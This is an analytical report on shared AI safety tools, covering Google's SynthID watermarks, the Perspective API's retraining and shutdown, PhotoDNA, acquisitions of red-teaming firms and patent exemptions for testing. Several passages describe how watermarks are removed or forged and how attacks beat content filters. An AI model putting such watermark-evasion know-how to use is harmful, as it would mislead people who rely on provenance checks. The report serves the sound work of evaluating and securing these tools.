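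Current use of RSS in vehicles is harder to establish. Most of the adopters Mobileye names date from the model's first years. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) lists Baidu; Valeo, a French parts supplier that was contributing to research; and an Arizona institute that based its testing on RSS. These announcements range from running the code in a driving platform to studying the model, and none shows what the same organisations were using in 2026.

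The IEEE standard is still in force. A 2025 amendment added lane changes and more types of road user, and IEEE lists no further projects under way. Mobileye's RSS page still described the standard as "forthcoming" in August 2026, four years after its publication, though the page may just have been out of date. The ANSI National Accreditation Board's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) shows that Nvidia had gained accreditation as an inspection body. Counting users of IEEE 2846 would be difficult, because a company can build the standard's assumptions into a private safety model without telling anyone, and a person watching the car could not tell which standard its engineers had followed.

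## Is Google's SynthID becoming the shared watermark for AI content?

The IEEE group avoided choosing between Mobileye's safety model and Nvidia's by standardising the assumptions behind both. A similar compromise is harder for watermarks, because a detector either recognises a company's mark or it doesn't. SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is the clearest current case of rivals adopting one company's safety tool. OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao mark content with it.

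For images, SynthID is probably becoming a de facto standard. But Meta, ByteDance and Anthropic use their own marks, and Google owns the public detector that covers several companies' SynthID marks.

### From Google's images to its rivals'

DeepMind launched SynthID on August 29, 2023, as a trial for a limited group of Google Cloud customers using the image generator Imagen. Five weeks earlier, several large technology companies had promised the White House to work on ways to show where content came from, according to a history of SynthID by the advertising trade site PPC Land. Google DeepMind (2024) announced versions for text and video in May 2024. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) reports that Nvidia became the first industry partner in early 2025, when it agreed to mark videos from its Cosmos models.

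On May 19, 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* named OpenAI, Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as additional adopters. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* described OpenAI as the first major rival to put the watermark in its own output. OpenAI started with images and added audio in July. That month, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also listed Apple as a partner.

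Google had counted 10 billion items watermarked with SynthID by May 2025, and 20 billion by November 2025, according to its *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. By May 2026 the count was over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. It reached 180 billion images and videos by October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

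These totals may not all count the same thing. Google's figure for May 2025 was 10 billion "pieces of content", but five months later *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) gave a figure of ten billion "images and video frames". A ten-second clip contains a few hundred frames. Google also marks its own output automatically, so the totals mostly reflect how much Google's customers generate. The number of companies that have chosen SynthID is better evidence of whether it is becoming a standard, and that number is still small.

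### How the text watermark works

Outsiders can examine the text version of SynthID most fully, because *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it in Nature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID changes only how the software makes that pick.

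1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to compute a number called the seed. The seed looks random, but anyone with the key can compute it again.
2. The seed gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, the scores look like coin flips. The same word can score 1 in one sentence and 0 in the next.
3. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. A likely word may come up more than once.
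4. In each pair the higher score wins, and chance decides ties. The winners meet in a new round with fresh scores until one token remains, which becomes the next token of the text.

A three-round tournament needs eight candidates for each token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion, so the software can instead calculate how the tournament would change the token probabilities. To check a text, a detector with the key recomputes the scores of the text's tokens and averages them, which doesn't require the language model.

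This example uses a tournament with one round and, for simplicity, treats each token as a word. Unmarked text averages 0.5, because each word is as likely to score 1 as 0. If the two candidate words always differ, their scores are equally likely to be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. The winner scores 1 in three of these four cases, so marked text averages 0.75. Over 100 words, marked text totals about 75 and unmarked text about 50. The unmarked total has a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so the marked total is about five standard deviations higher. Unmarked text would reach 75 by chance about once in 3.5 million tries.

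The mark is much weaker in predictable text. Suppose the two draws are the same word 60 per cent of the time, as they might be in a list of capital cities. The tournament has no effect when the draws match, so those words average 0.5, while the rest still average 0.75. The overall average falls to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6. Over 100 words, marked text would then total about 60 and unmarked text about 50, a gap of two standard deviations. A detector that flagged every total of 60 or more would wrongly flag about 3 per cent of unmarked texts and miss nearly half of the marked ones. Restoring the gap to five standard deviations would take about 625 words.

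Each extra round adds evidence of the watermark to each word but reduces the variety among the candidates, so later rounds add less. If the model is certain to write a sentence in only one way, no number of rounds can mark it. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, which suggests the text watermark could weaken as models improve.

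### The experiment on Gemini users

Few would adopt a watermark that made a chatbot's answers worse. When each match in SynthID's tournament has two candidates, every word's probability stays the same on average across all possible seeds, because the scores aren't biased towards any word in advance. Larger matches make the watermark stronger but reduce quality somewhat.

Google tested the gentler version of the watermark on users of its chatbot, Gemini. It sent a random share of their questions to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, and collected about 20 million responses. Users' thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher for the watermarked model and their thumbs-down rate 0.02 per cent lower. Both differences were small enough to be chance. In a separate comparison on 3,000 questions, human raters had no significant preference. On one of Google's smaller models, the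 30-round tournament added 0.57 per cent to the time per token.

The live experiment is strong evidence that users do not mind the watermark, but it did not measure the detector's accuracy. Dathathri and colleagues studied that on smaller public models, and in the main comparison they set the detector to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked text. At that setting, a university that checked 5,000 honestly written essays would wrongly accuse about 50 students. The team also tested letting the detector give no verdict in doubtful cases, which can avoid some of these errors.

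### How the image watermark works

SynthID marks an image after the generator has finished it. A neural network called the encoder changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that depends on the picture. A second network, the decoder, checks an image for that pattern and returns a score. DeepMind trained both networks to keep the pattern detectable after everyday changes such as compression and resizing.

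The decoder can also recover a payload, a short hidden message used to distinguish one model or customer from another. SynthID-O, the version for outside partners, can carry 136 bits. Because the encoder works on finished images, OpenAI could add SynthID without rebuilding its image generator, and one detector can cover many companies. Gowal and colleagues chose the design largely for such practical reasons. Its main drawback is that every mark alters the picture a little, so the team relied on human raters to judge whether the change was visible. The design can also leave some pictures unmarked, such as those that are almost all one colour.

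The text watermark comes close to Kerckhoffs's ideal of keeping only the key secret, but the image watermark doesn't, because anyone with the trained networks can work out how to defeat them. Gowal and colleagues say that removing the mark would be "particularly easy" if the models were open. The image watermark's weights therefore have to stay secret, as a content filter's do.

### What Google has opened

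| Layer | Text | Images, video and audio |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Published in detail | Image method published in outline |
| Code | Open, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Closed |
| Trained networks | Not needed to add the mark | Closed, with a version for partners |
| Keys | Google's are secret; other developers choose their own | Secret |
| Detector | Open code, useful only with the right key | Public website since October 2026; no copy to download |
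| Patents | Licence included with the open code | No general licence announced |

Google has openly released the code for a good method of watermarking text, but this has not created a common watermark. Any developer can build the code into a model and choose a key, but a detector needs that same key. If two developers keep their keys private, neither can read the other's marks, even though both run identical code. Google's public website checks images, video and audio, but not text.

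Patent rights are the least clear part. Google's text code is under Apache 2.0, which includes a patent licence from everyone who contributes to the code, so developers who use it have some protection against patent claims by Google. That protection does not extend to the image, video and audio methods, and Google's announcements of May 2025 and May 2026 do not mention patents. This matters little to partners, which use the watermark with Google's agreement, but it could matter to a company that read the description of the image method and trained its own encoder and decoder.

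### The adopters' terms, and whose detector reads whose marks

Google offers the image watermark through partnerships. Neither its May 2026 announcement nor OpenAI's gives a price, a duration or a right to keep using SynthID if the partnership ends. Gowal and colleagues describe how such a service can work. The partner gets access to an encoder and a decoder, the payload distinguishes the partner's content from other customers', and the partner decides whether to offer detection to the public.

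OpenAI has done that with a tool called Verify, which looks for SynthID marks and signed metadata in images and audio. OpenAI says Verify is designed to find only the marks in OpenAI's own content. When OpenAI previewed the tool in May 2026, it said it aimed to support checks across platforms in the coming months.

Google's detector covers more companies than OpenAI's tool, which can't tell whether a picture came from Google. Google opened its detector to selected testers in 2025, and *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public website in October 2026. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). ElevenLabs was not on the list, although Google had named it as an adopter in May. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands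 globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Apple's models will follow "soon".

Visitors to Google's site have to sign in and face daily limits, and the terms forbid using software to check files in bulk. The site deletes each upload after giving a result but keeps a fingerprint of the file for 24 hours. Google has a separate detection service for businesses, which it offered first to selected partners, including Shutterstock and Canva. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* reported that other organisations could register for early access.

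Someone checking whether AI made a picture may still need to use several websites. A summer 2026 review by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) listed separate detectors from Meta, which uses a watermark called Content Seal, and from ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Anthropic introduced its own text watermark in August 2026.

### C2PA, and why OpenAI uses both

The main alternative to a hidden mark is an open standard for signed metadata. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to write one. The Next Web reports that the coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026 and that ISO has approved the standard. Google and OpenAI sit on the coalition's steering committee.

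Software that follows the standard attaches a record to a file of which tool made it, when, and what edits followed. The company behind the software digitally signs the record. Anyone can check the signature, so a newspaper can build its own checker and run it on a million files without asking Google or OpenAI. Camera makers use the same standard to mark real photographs, which SynthID was not designed to do.

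C2PA metadata is easy to remove. A screenshot copies the picture without it, and many websites discard it when a user uploads a file. A SynthID mark is in the pixels, so it can survive both, but it carries far less information. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this difference as the reason for using the two together on images. OpenAI's checking service for developers reports the C2PA and SynthID results separately, so a file can fail one check and pass the other. OpenAI's audio carries only SynthID.

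The watermark paired with C2PA metadata does not have to be Google's. *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, from heise online, reports that the watermarking company Digimarc has linked its own marks to this metadata since 2023. A Digimarc mark can contain an identifier that leads back to the original metadata after someone has stripped that metadata from the file.

### How well SynthID has held up

The best published figures for the image watermark come from DeepMind. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs with SynthID-O and seven publicly released alternatives, then altered the copies in 30 ordinary ways. They set each detector to flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked images by mistake. With each alteration at its most severe, the SynthID-O detector found 99.72 per cent of the marks, compared with 83.37 per cent for the runner-up, a watermark that Meta has released openly. On combinations of severe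 alterations, the figures were 98.06 and 55.96 per cent.

That is a large lead, but DeepMind chose the alterations and designed SynthID with such everyday changes in mind. The benchmark did not include an attacker trying to remove the mark. It also covered the partners' version, so it does not establish the error rate of Google's public website, which, as Rijo points out, publishes no accuracy rates.

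Independent researchers have had more success testing the text version, because the code is open. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) used the open code with Gemma 2, a model whose weights Google had released, instead of testing Gemini. Google's own services return only a yes or no, whereas the open code gives a score that researchers can track as the text changes. According to PPC Land, research published in August 2025 found that the text mark weakens substantially under edits that keep the meaning. Dathathri and colleagues had already named editing as a limitation.

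PPC Land describes one large independent attack on SynthID's image watermark. In March 2026 Alosh Denny published an analysis of about 123,000 Gemini images and reported a 91 per cent fall in one measure of the watermark's signal, with no visible damage to the images. The same findings would allow someone to add the watermark to a real photograph. The 91 per cent figure is based on a pattern that Denny found in the images, not on how often Google's detector missed them. According to PPC Land, nobody had replicated the work and Google had not published a response.

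A forged watermark could do more harm than a missing one, since a politician could use it to dismiss a genuine photograph as fake. Making a watermark harder to remove does not prevent this and may increase the risk. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites research that found a trade-off in text watermarks between resisting removal and resisting forgery. If a watermark survives heavy editing, someone can change what a passage says and it will still appear to be the model's work.

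Journalists have checked the detectors on a much smaller scale, with mixed results:

- In July 2026 SynthID exposed a widely shared picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell as a fake, although people had passed it around as screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.
- The EBU found that Google's detector missed an altered copy of an image made with Google's AI.
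- The American fact-checkers Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini kept repeating its result for the first file in a conversation when they uploaded others. Google said in July that it had fixed the fault, which lay in the chatbot and not in the watermark.
- The British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) found that the detector flagged five images posted by politicians who said they had not used AI. Google then updated the detector.

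The last case is hard to interpret because SynthID can mark a real photograph edited with AI, and a politician may not know what an assistant did to a picture. But Google's decision to change the detector suggests that at least some of the five results were wrong.

Google says people make a million verification requests a day. If half of those requests involved files without the watermark, the public detector would raise about 500 false alarms a day even at the 0.1 per cent error rate of DeepMind's benchmark.

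### One watermark or one gatekeeper?

A single shared watermark would make AI content easier to check. Without one, a journalist with a picture of unknown origin has to try every company's detector, while a forger only has to defeat the mark on that one picture. Each new adopter makes the shared system more useful, which gives Google a reason to let rivals in. Gowal and colleagues argue that watermarking can help against misinformation only if it covers content consistently, with as few schemes as possible.

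SynthID also seems to be better than the free alternatives. Under severe alteration, an open watermark misses 17 marked images in 100, while SynthID misses fewer than one, so the open watermark is not as good a substitute for SynthID as CCM was for OCB. The argument for depending on Google would be much weaker if an independent laboratory found a much smaller gap.

The objection is that Google would decide what counts as proof. It sets the detector's threshold, chooses whose marks the site will read, and can change the decoder at any time. After the update that followed Full Fact's investigation, the same photograph could get a different result than it had a week earlier, and nobody outside Google could see why. Google is also one of the largest producers of AI-generated images and, unlike the owner of a US certification mark, is allowed to judge its own products.

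Some of Google's restrictions have a good technical reason. Gowal and colleagues list query limits among their defences against attackers. But the ban on bulk checks also stops an honest researcher from running 10,000 photographs through the site to measure its error rate. The site is also awkward for journalists with confidential material, since they have to give Google each file they want checked.

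A shared watermark is also a single point of failure. An attack that works on SynthID may work on images from every company that uses it, and Google would have to fix the weakness for all of them. It could update the decoder quickly, but it can't recall the billions of images that already carry the old watermark.

Even if everyone could use the detector, it would not settle whether a picture is real. Many generators add no watermark, so a negative result proves little. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) warns that such tools can create false confidence in whatever they seem to clear. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible label from its AI images while keeping the hidden watermark (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Without the label, viewers have no warning that an image is AI-generated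 unless someone runs it through a detector.

On balance, a widely shared image watermark is worth having, but Google should not be the only organisation that can read it in images from different companies. Google could let several independent bodies run the decoder under agreed security rules without publishing the networks. It set some precedent in 2025 when it announced that it would work with the verification company GetReal Security on detecting the mark. The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content adds to the outside pressure by giving its signatories until February 2027 to make detection work across their different watermarks.

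A more thorough solution would put a cryptographic signature inside the watermark, so that anyone could verify it without being able to forge it. Gowal and colleagues list this as future work and expect it to need larger payloads. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, almost four times what SynthID-O can hide in a picture, and each extra bit makes the mark easier to see or destroy.

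## What does it cost to depend on a safety tool that someone else controls?

OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao now mark pictures with a watermark that Google can change or withdraw. A company that builds its product around someone else's content filter or test suite also risks the owner changing or withdrawing it. How much the company could lose depends mainly on what it would have to pay to stop using the tool.

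### Switching costs

Economists call the expense of changing suppliers a switching cost. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) explains that large switching costs lock in a buyer after the first purchase, though rarely completely. The buyer stays as long as the extra charges from the tool's owner total less than the cost of leaving. If leaving costs S dollars and the buyer looks T years ahead, the owner can charge up to S ÷ T dollars a year more than an equally good rival.

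To replace the content filter sold by Tarn, the invented company from earlier, a customer has to connect a new filter to its chatbot, tune it so that it doesn't block too many harmless answers, and repeat the tests that showed the old one worked. The figures below are also invented.

| Cost of leaving Tarn | With Tarn's private interface and tests | With an open interface and shared tests |
|---|---|---|
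| Connecting the new filter | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Retuning it | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Validating it again | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Most that Tarn can overcharge per year, over three years | $200,000 | $50,000 |

The open interface and shared tests could save this customer up to $150,000 a year even if it never left Tarn. These sums ignore interest, and at 10 per cent a year Tarn's margin in the first column rises to about $241,000, because the customer would pay the cost of leaving immediately and the cost of staying later. A rival could reduce that margin by offering to pay part of the customer's moving costs.

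Tarn could also keep its price steady and let the filter fall behind. The customer would put up with this as long as it valued the lost quality at less than $200,000 a year. But much of the harm from a dangerous answer falls on the chatbot's users and on strangers, and the customer may not count that harm.

Companies offer low introductory prices to win customers who will be profitable once locked in. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In the simplest models the buyer loses nothing, since filter makers that expected to overcharge by $600,000 later would offer discounts worth as much now. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that the discounts and overcharges usually balance so neatly. Contracts often leave future prices open, and a low price followed by a high one gives buyers the wrong signals about when to switch. On balance they expect switching costs to raise prices,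 and they favour policies that make rival products compatible.

In 2026 some of OpenAI's customers faced this problem with Evals, a hosted service where developers kept test questions and graders, the programs that mark a model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on June 3 that it would close the service, made existing tests read-only from October 31 and set the shutdown for November 30. It recommended Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, as the replacement.

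The migration guide, OpenAI's *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (2026), has developers recreate each test by hand. It warns that some scores may differ between the two systems and advises developers to validate the recreated graders before relying on them. Gonzales (2026) notes in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* that a test that never ran can be harder to notice than one that failed, especially if the release software still approves the release. Moving to another tool later should take less work, though, because Promptfoo keeps the tests in a file that developers can store with their own code.

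### Withdrawal and silent change: the Perspective API

When the owner of a tool closes it, every user has to do all the work of leaving it, at a time the owner chooses. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, is about to close the Perspective API, a free service that rates the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will end on December 31, 2026, and that users will get no direct help with migration. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool.

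*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter the models' training text in 29. Perspective was popular because it was free from its launch in 2017, answered in a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, a scale that a university group could hardly have paid for. It detected hate speech poorly in realistic conditions, but academic models did worse. Researchers also kept using it so they could compare their results with those of colleagues who had used it.

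The comparisons were less sound than they looked, because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time and users could not request a specific version by number. Jigsaw announced updates through a mailing group but warned that it could not announce every one.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on published results. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them offensively. Its makers had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020 and counted those above 0.5 as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023, the number of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 openings had dropped below the threshold, and 232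 had risen above it.

The team then rescored the saved answers of 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark that was only about six months old. The measured share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 climbed from 35th place to 23rd, although neither the model nor its answers had changed. The new toxicity scores were mostly lower, so a researcher who scored a new safety technique in 2023 and copied its competitors' scores from an older paper would have made the technique look better than it was.

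The later scores may well have been more accurate. An early version of Perspective had rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and slurs change over time, so Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain. The harm came from replacing the old model without telling users or leaving them a way to call it. As an easy safeguard, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a new model, and rescore everything if the results have changed.

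After December nobody will be able to do that with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will help with historical comparisons but not with scoring new text. They have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and its instructions to the people who labelled the training data. Jigsaw could also have handed the project to another organisation, as Meta did in 2022 with its Dynabench testing platform.

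Smaller users have a more immediate problem. On the support forum of Discourse, a program for running online communities, one administrator wrote that Perspective was their community's only toxicity tool. Others recommended a general language model, which would restore the lost function but not necessarily the stability. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI, too, may change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name developers use to call it.

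### Free but closed: PhotoDNA

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is an older free tool with tighter controls. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed it in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. It turns an image into a fingerprint, called a hash, which an online platform compares with the hashes of known images. Thorn's *Microsoft’s PhotoDNA* reports that more than 100 companies, including Facebook and Twitter, have received it.

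Platforms can get PhotoDNA in two ways. They can send images to Microsoft's cloud service, which is free for customers vetted by a third party. Microsoft limits this service to images of child exploitation and requires customers to let it monitor and audit their use, according to its *PhotoDNA FAQ*. Platforms can also run the code themselves under a free sublicence from the Tech Coalition, an industry group that usually answers applications within a week and helps with installation. The sublicence now also covers terrorist content and intimate images of adults shared without their consent.

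Meta, by contrast, published the code for PDQ, a similar fingerprinting method, in 2019. Any platform can run, inspect and change PDQ without applying for permission, but offenders can also study the code to find ways around it. PhotoDNA's vetting makes it harder for offenders to do this. However, it also leaves researchers without a licence no official copy for testing Microsoft's claim that nobody can turn a fingerprint back into a picture.

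PDQ's code is free, but a platform that uses PhotoDNA can't simply switch to it, because the two methods produce different fingerprints for the same picture. The platform would need a new list of fingerprints, and it can't compile one itself because it would need the original images, which are a crime to possess in many countries. The organisations that hold these images lawfully have to compute the new fingerprints. If they supplied every entry in both formats, most of the difficulty of switching would disappear, even if Microsoft kept PhotoDNA closed.

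In theory, lock-in lets a tool's owner exploit its users, but the owner won't necessarily do so. Microsoft, for example, offers PhotoDNA free and gains in reputation from its use. The more likely danger is that Microsoft will lose interest, since a free service costs it money every year. A platform that runs the PhotoDNA code on its own servers has some protection, because it could keep using the tool if the cloud service closed, provided its licence allowed this. Perspective's users lacked this protection because they never had a copy of the model.

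### When the owner changes

A safety tool can also pass to an owner with different interests. Large security companies have been buying the small firms that test and guard AI systems. By autumn 2025, Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* had counted eight such purchases in 18 months, totaling more than $2 billion. Palo Alto Networks paid $650 million for Protect AI, and Check Point paid about $300 million for Lakera.

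The buying continued in November 2026, when the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI, which monitors AI agents, and Dreadnode, which tests them (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). The reported price was $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). Dreadnode specializes in red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. By November 9, larger companies had bought or agreed to buy three of the six commercial red-teaming platforms listed in *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026).

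These deals have some benefits for customers. Forrester expects customers to get AI protection inside security software they already use, so they won't have to combine separate products. It also argues that a startup may be too small to meet every country's rules on its own. In Palo Alto Networks' announcement of the Protect AI deal, the defence contractor Leidos praised the chance to "rely on a single vendor" for scanning models, testing them with simulated attacks and protecting them in use.

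The same bundle makes leaving more expensive, because a customer that dislikes only the filter may have to replace the whole security platform or keep paying for a filter it no longer uses. Forrester advises buyers to ask whether the vendor will sell the AI tools separately, and to press for clear terms on support and price.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a more delicate problem, because developers use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with its rivals'. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said that more than 350,000 developers use the tool, with teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. Promptfoo's code repository lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users. When OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on March 9, it said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that do office work, and continue to develop the open-source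 project. Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would stay open source and keep supporting many companies' models, and argued that OpenAI's money and research would help them improve it.

OpenAI has so far kept Promptfoo's code open, as it promised. Agent Security Index found in November that Promptfoo still had its MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software, and that its latest release was two weeks old. If OpenAI closed later versions, other developers could continue developing the last open one.

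They would find it hard to keep up, though. New attacks on AI models appear all the time, and a test suite becomes outdated unless somebody adds them. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* counted over 248 contributors, but the company also had 23 employees, and most volunteers on such projects contribute only occasionally. Neither OpenAI nor the founders said how long their promises would last. OpenAI could keep them exactly as worded and still put its best new tests only into Frontier. It could also be slow to add attacks that make its own models look bad. Critics could detect that by comparing Promptfoo with other open tools, such as Nvidia's garak or Microsoft's PyRIT, but somebody would have to keep doing it.

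Companies that get their safety tests as part of an agent platform may also find the platform hard to leave. According to Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypt the hidden reasoning that their agents carry from one step to the next. A developer can store the encrypted reasoning and send it back, but can't read it or give it to another company's model. Mozilla.ai has an interest in this complaint because it is promoting its own open alternative. Still, a customer that left such a platform would have to rebuild its agents and its safety tests at the same time.

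### One flaw in every product

Any tool that many companies share, such as SynthID, is a single point of failure. Whether that is worse than having many separate tools depends on the harm.

Suppose ten chatbot companies each have a filter, and a new attack has a 5 per cent chance of beating any given filter. If the filters fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion. If all ten companies use the same filter, the chance is 5 per cent. An attack gets through at half a company on average in both cases, but with a shared filter the failures happen all at once, so customers have no safe competitor among the ten to move to until the fault is fixed.

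Someone seeking instructions for a poison needs only one chatbot whose filter fails. If each filter has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten independent filters fails is about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single shared filter. By this estimate, a shared filter is safer against the worst kinds of misuse, provided it is as good as the separate filters and attackers don't try much harder to beat it. They probably will try harder, because breaking a shared filter brings a larger reward.

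Real filters are also less independent than those in the example. Detoxify, the open toxicity classifier that researchers use most, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so Hartmann and colleagues conclude that it inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. A developer who replaced Perspective with Detoxify would probably still get many of the same mistakes.

Perspective's history suggests that a shared flaw can also stay hidden. The service flags African-American English as toxic too often. When developers used it to filter their training data, they removed a disproportionate amount of that dialect, which Hartmann and colleagues argue left the models worse at understanding it. Researchers then graded language models with the same tool, which could not detect what the filtering had removed. It also scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a model could have insulted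 people in Hindi and still received a good grade. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this loop is qualitative, and nobody has measured how much worse it made any particular model.

Defenders of shared tools reply that more users means more testing and faster repair. Perspective's history partly supports them. Researchers evaluated it against their own benchmarks in 83 of the 241 papers. Jigsaw published evidence of its bias against identity terms and ran a public competition to reduce it. Each retraining reached every user at once, whereas ten separate suppliers would each have had to find and fix the same fault. Hartmann and colleagues also concede that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw disclosed so much, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

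But outsiders could not trace the cause of the bias they measured, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training texts. Extra users therefore improve a tool most when they can examine how its owner made it and when the owner acts on what they find. A developer can keep using a shared filter and still limit the damage from a hidden flaw by grading the finished model with a different method. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human judgments where possible. These are slower and more expensive than an automatic score, but they don't come from the tool that filtered the data.

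## Can outsiders test a safety method they have no licence to use?

Researchers could measure Perspective's faults because Jigsaw let them send it text for free. Other owners may not give outsiders that access. In much of Europe, patent law lets outsiders experiment on a patented method without a licence, whereas American law gives them almost no protection. But many AI safety tools run on their owners' servers, so the terms of service usually matter more than the patent.

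### The American exemption for experiments

US courts have long recognised a small exception to patent rights for experiments. Justice Joseph Story, who introduced it in 1813, doubted that Congress meant to punish someone for building a patented machine to find out whether it worked as its inventor described. An outsider testing a patented content filter would be doing much the same. Saunders's *Renting space on the shoulders of giants* also lists testing whether a device works as claimed among the uses the exception protected.

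The Federal Circuit narrowed the experimental use defence in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). The physicist John Madey had moved his laser equipment from Stanford to Duke in 1989, and he held two patents covering some of it. Duke removed him as the laboratory's director in 1997 and he resigned the next year, but Duke kept using the equipment. When Madey sued, a district court excused much of this use because Duke's research was academic and non-profit.

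The Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, rejected that reasoning and confined the exception to experiments done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". Research that furthers an institution's "legitimate business" does not qualify, even if nobody expects to make money from it. A university's business includes teaching students, raising its status and attracting grants, so almost any serious project falls outside the exception. The court sent the case back without holding Duke liable, so that the district court could apply the narrower test and consider the university's other defences.

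Suppose a university group in Ohio trains its own weights for the filter patented by Tarn, the invented company, to test whether the running total works as well in Urdu as in English. The group would use all four patented steps as part of its ordinary work, so it probably couldn't rely on the exception. Tarn might never sue, since suing a university for checking a safety claim would look bad, but the group would have to plan its project without knowing whether it would.

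Testing for the federal government may be safer. If someone uses a patented invention for the government and with its authorisation, the patent owner can't sue the user and can only claim compensation from the government. A laboratory that tests AI systems under a federal contract might qualify. The court left open whether an ordinary research grant would.

### The European exemption

The rule is more generous in the EU countries that share the Unified Patent Court. Article 27 of the *Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* exempts acts done for experimental purposes if they relate to the subject matter of the invention. This exemption does not depend on whether the experimenter is a university or has business reasons. Separate exemptions cover private, non-commercial acts and acts that the EU's software directive allows, such as some decompiling to make programs work together.

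The condition about subject matter separates experiments on an invention from experiments that merely use it. Most safety testing is of the first kind, which is protected. For example, a group that ran Tarn's method to measure how often it fails would be experimenting on the filter. If the group used the method to clean training data for an unrelated chatbot, it would probably need a licence.

The exemption for experiments less clearly covers commercial validation. Bird & Bird's *A guide to the UPC and the UP* explains that national courts applying similar rules have had to decide whether an act was an experiment or had some other purpose. One difficult case it discusses is a test done to show a third party that a product works. A laboratory that certifies filters for paying customers does something similar, so it shouldn't assume the exemption applies.

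### Terms of service

A research exemption lets a university build its own copy of a method but doesn't entitle it to the owner's weights, and testing that copy can't establish how well the owner's product works. To test the product, researchers normally have to open an account and accept the owner's terms.

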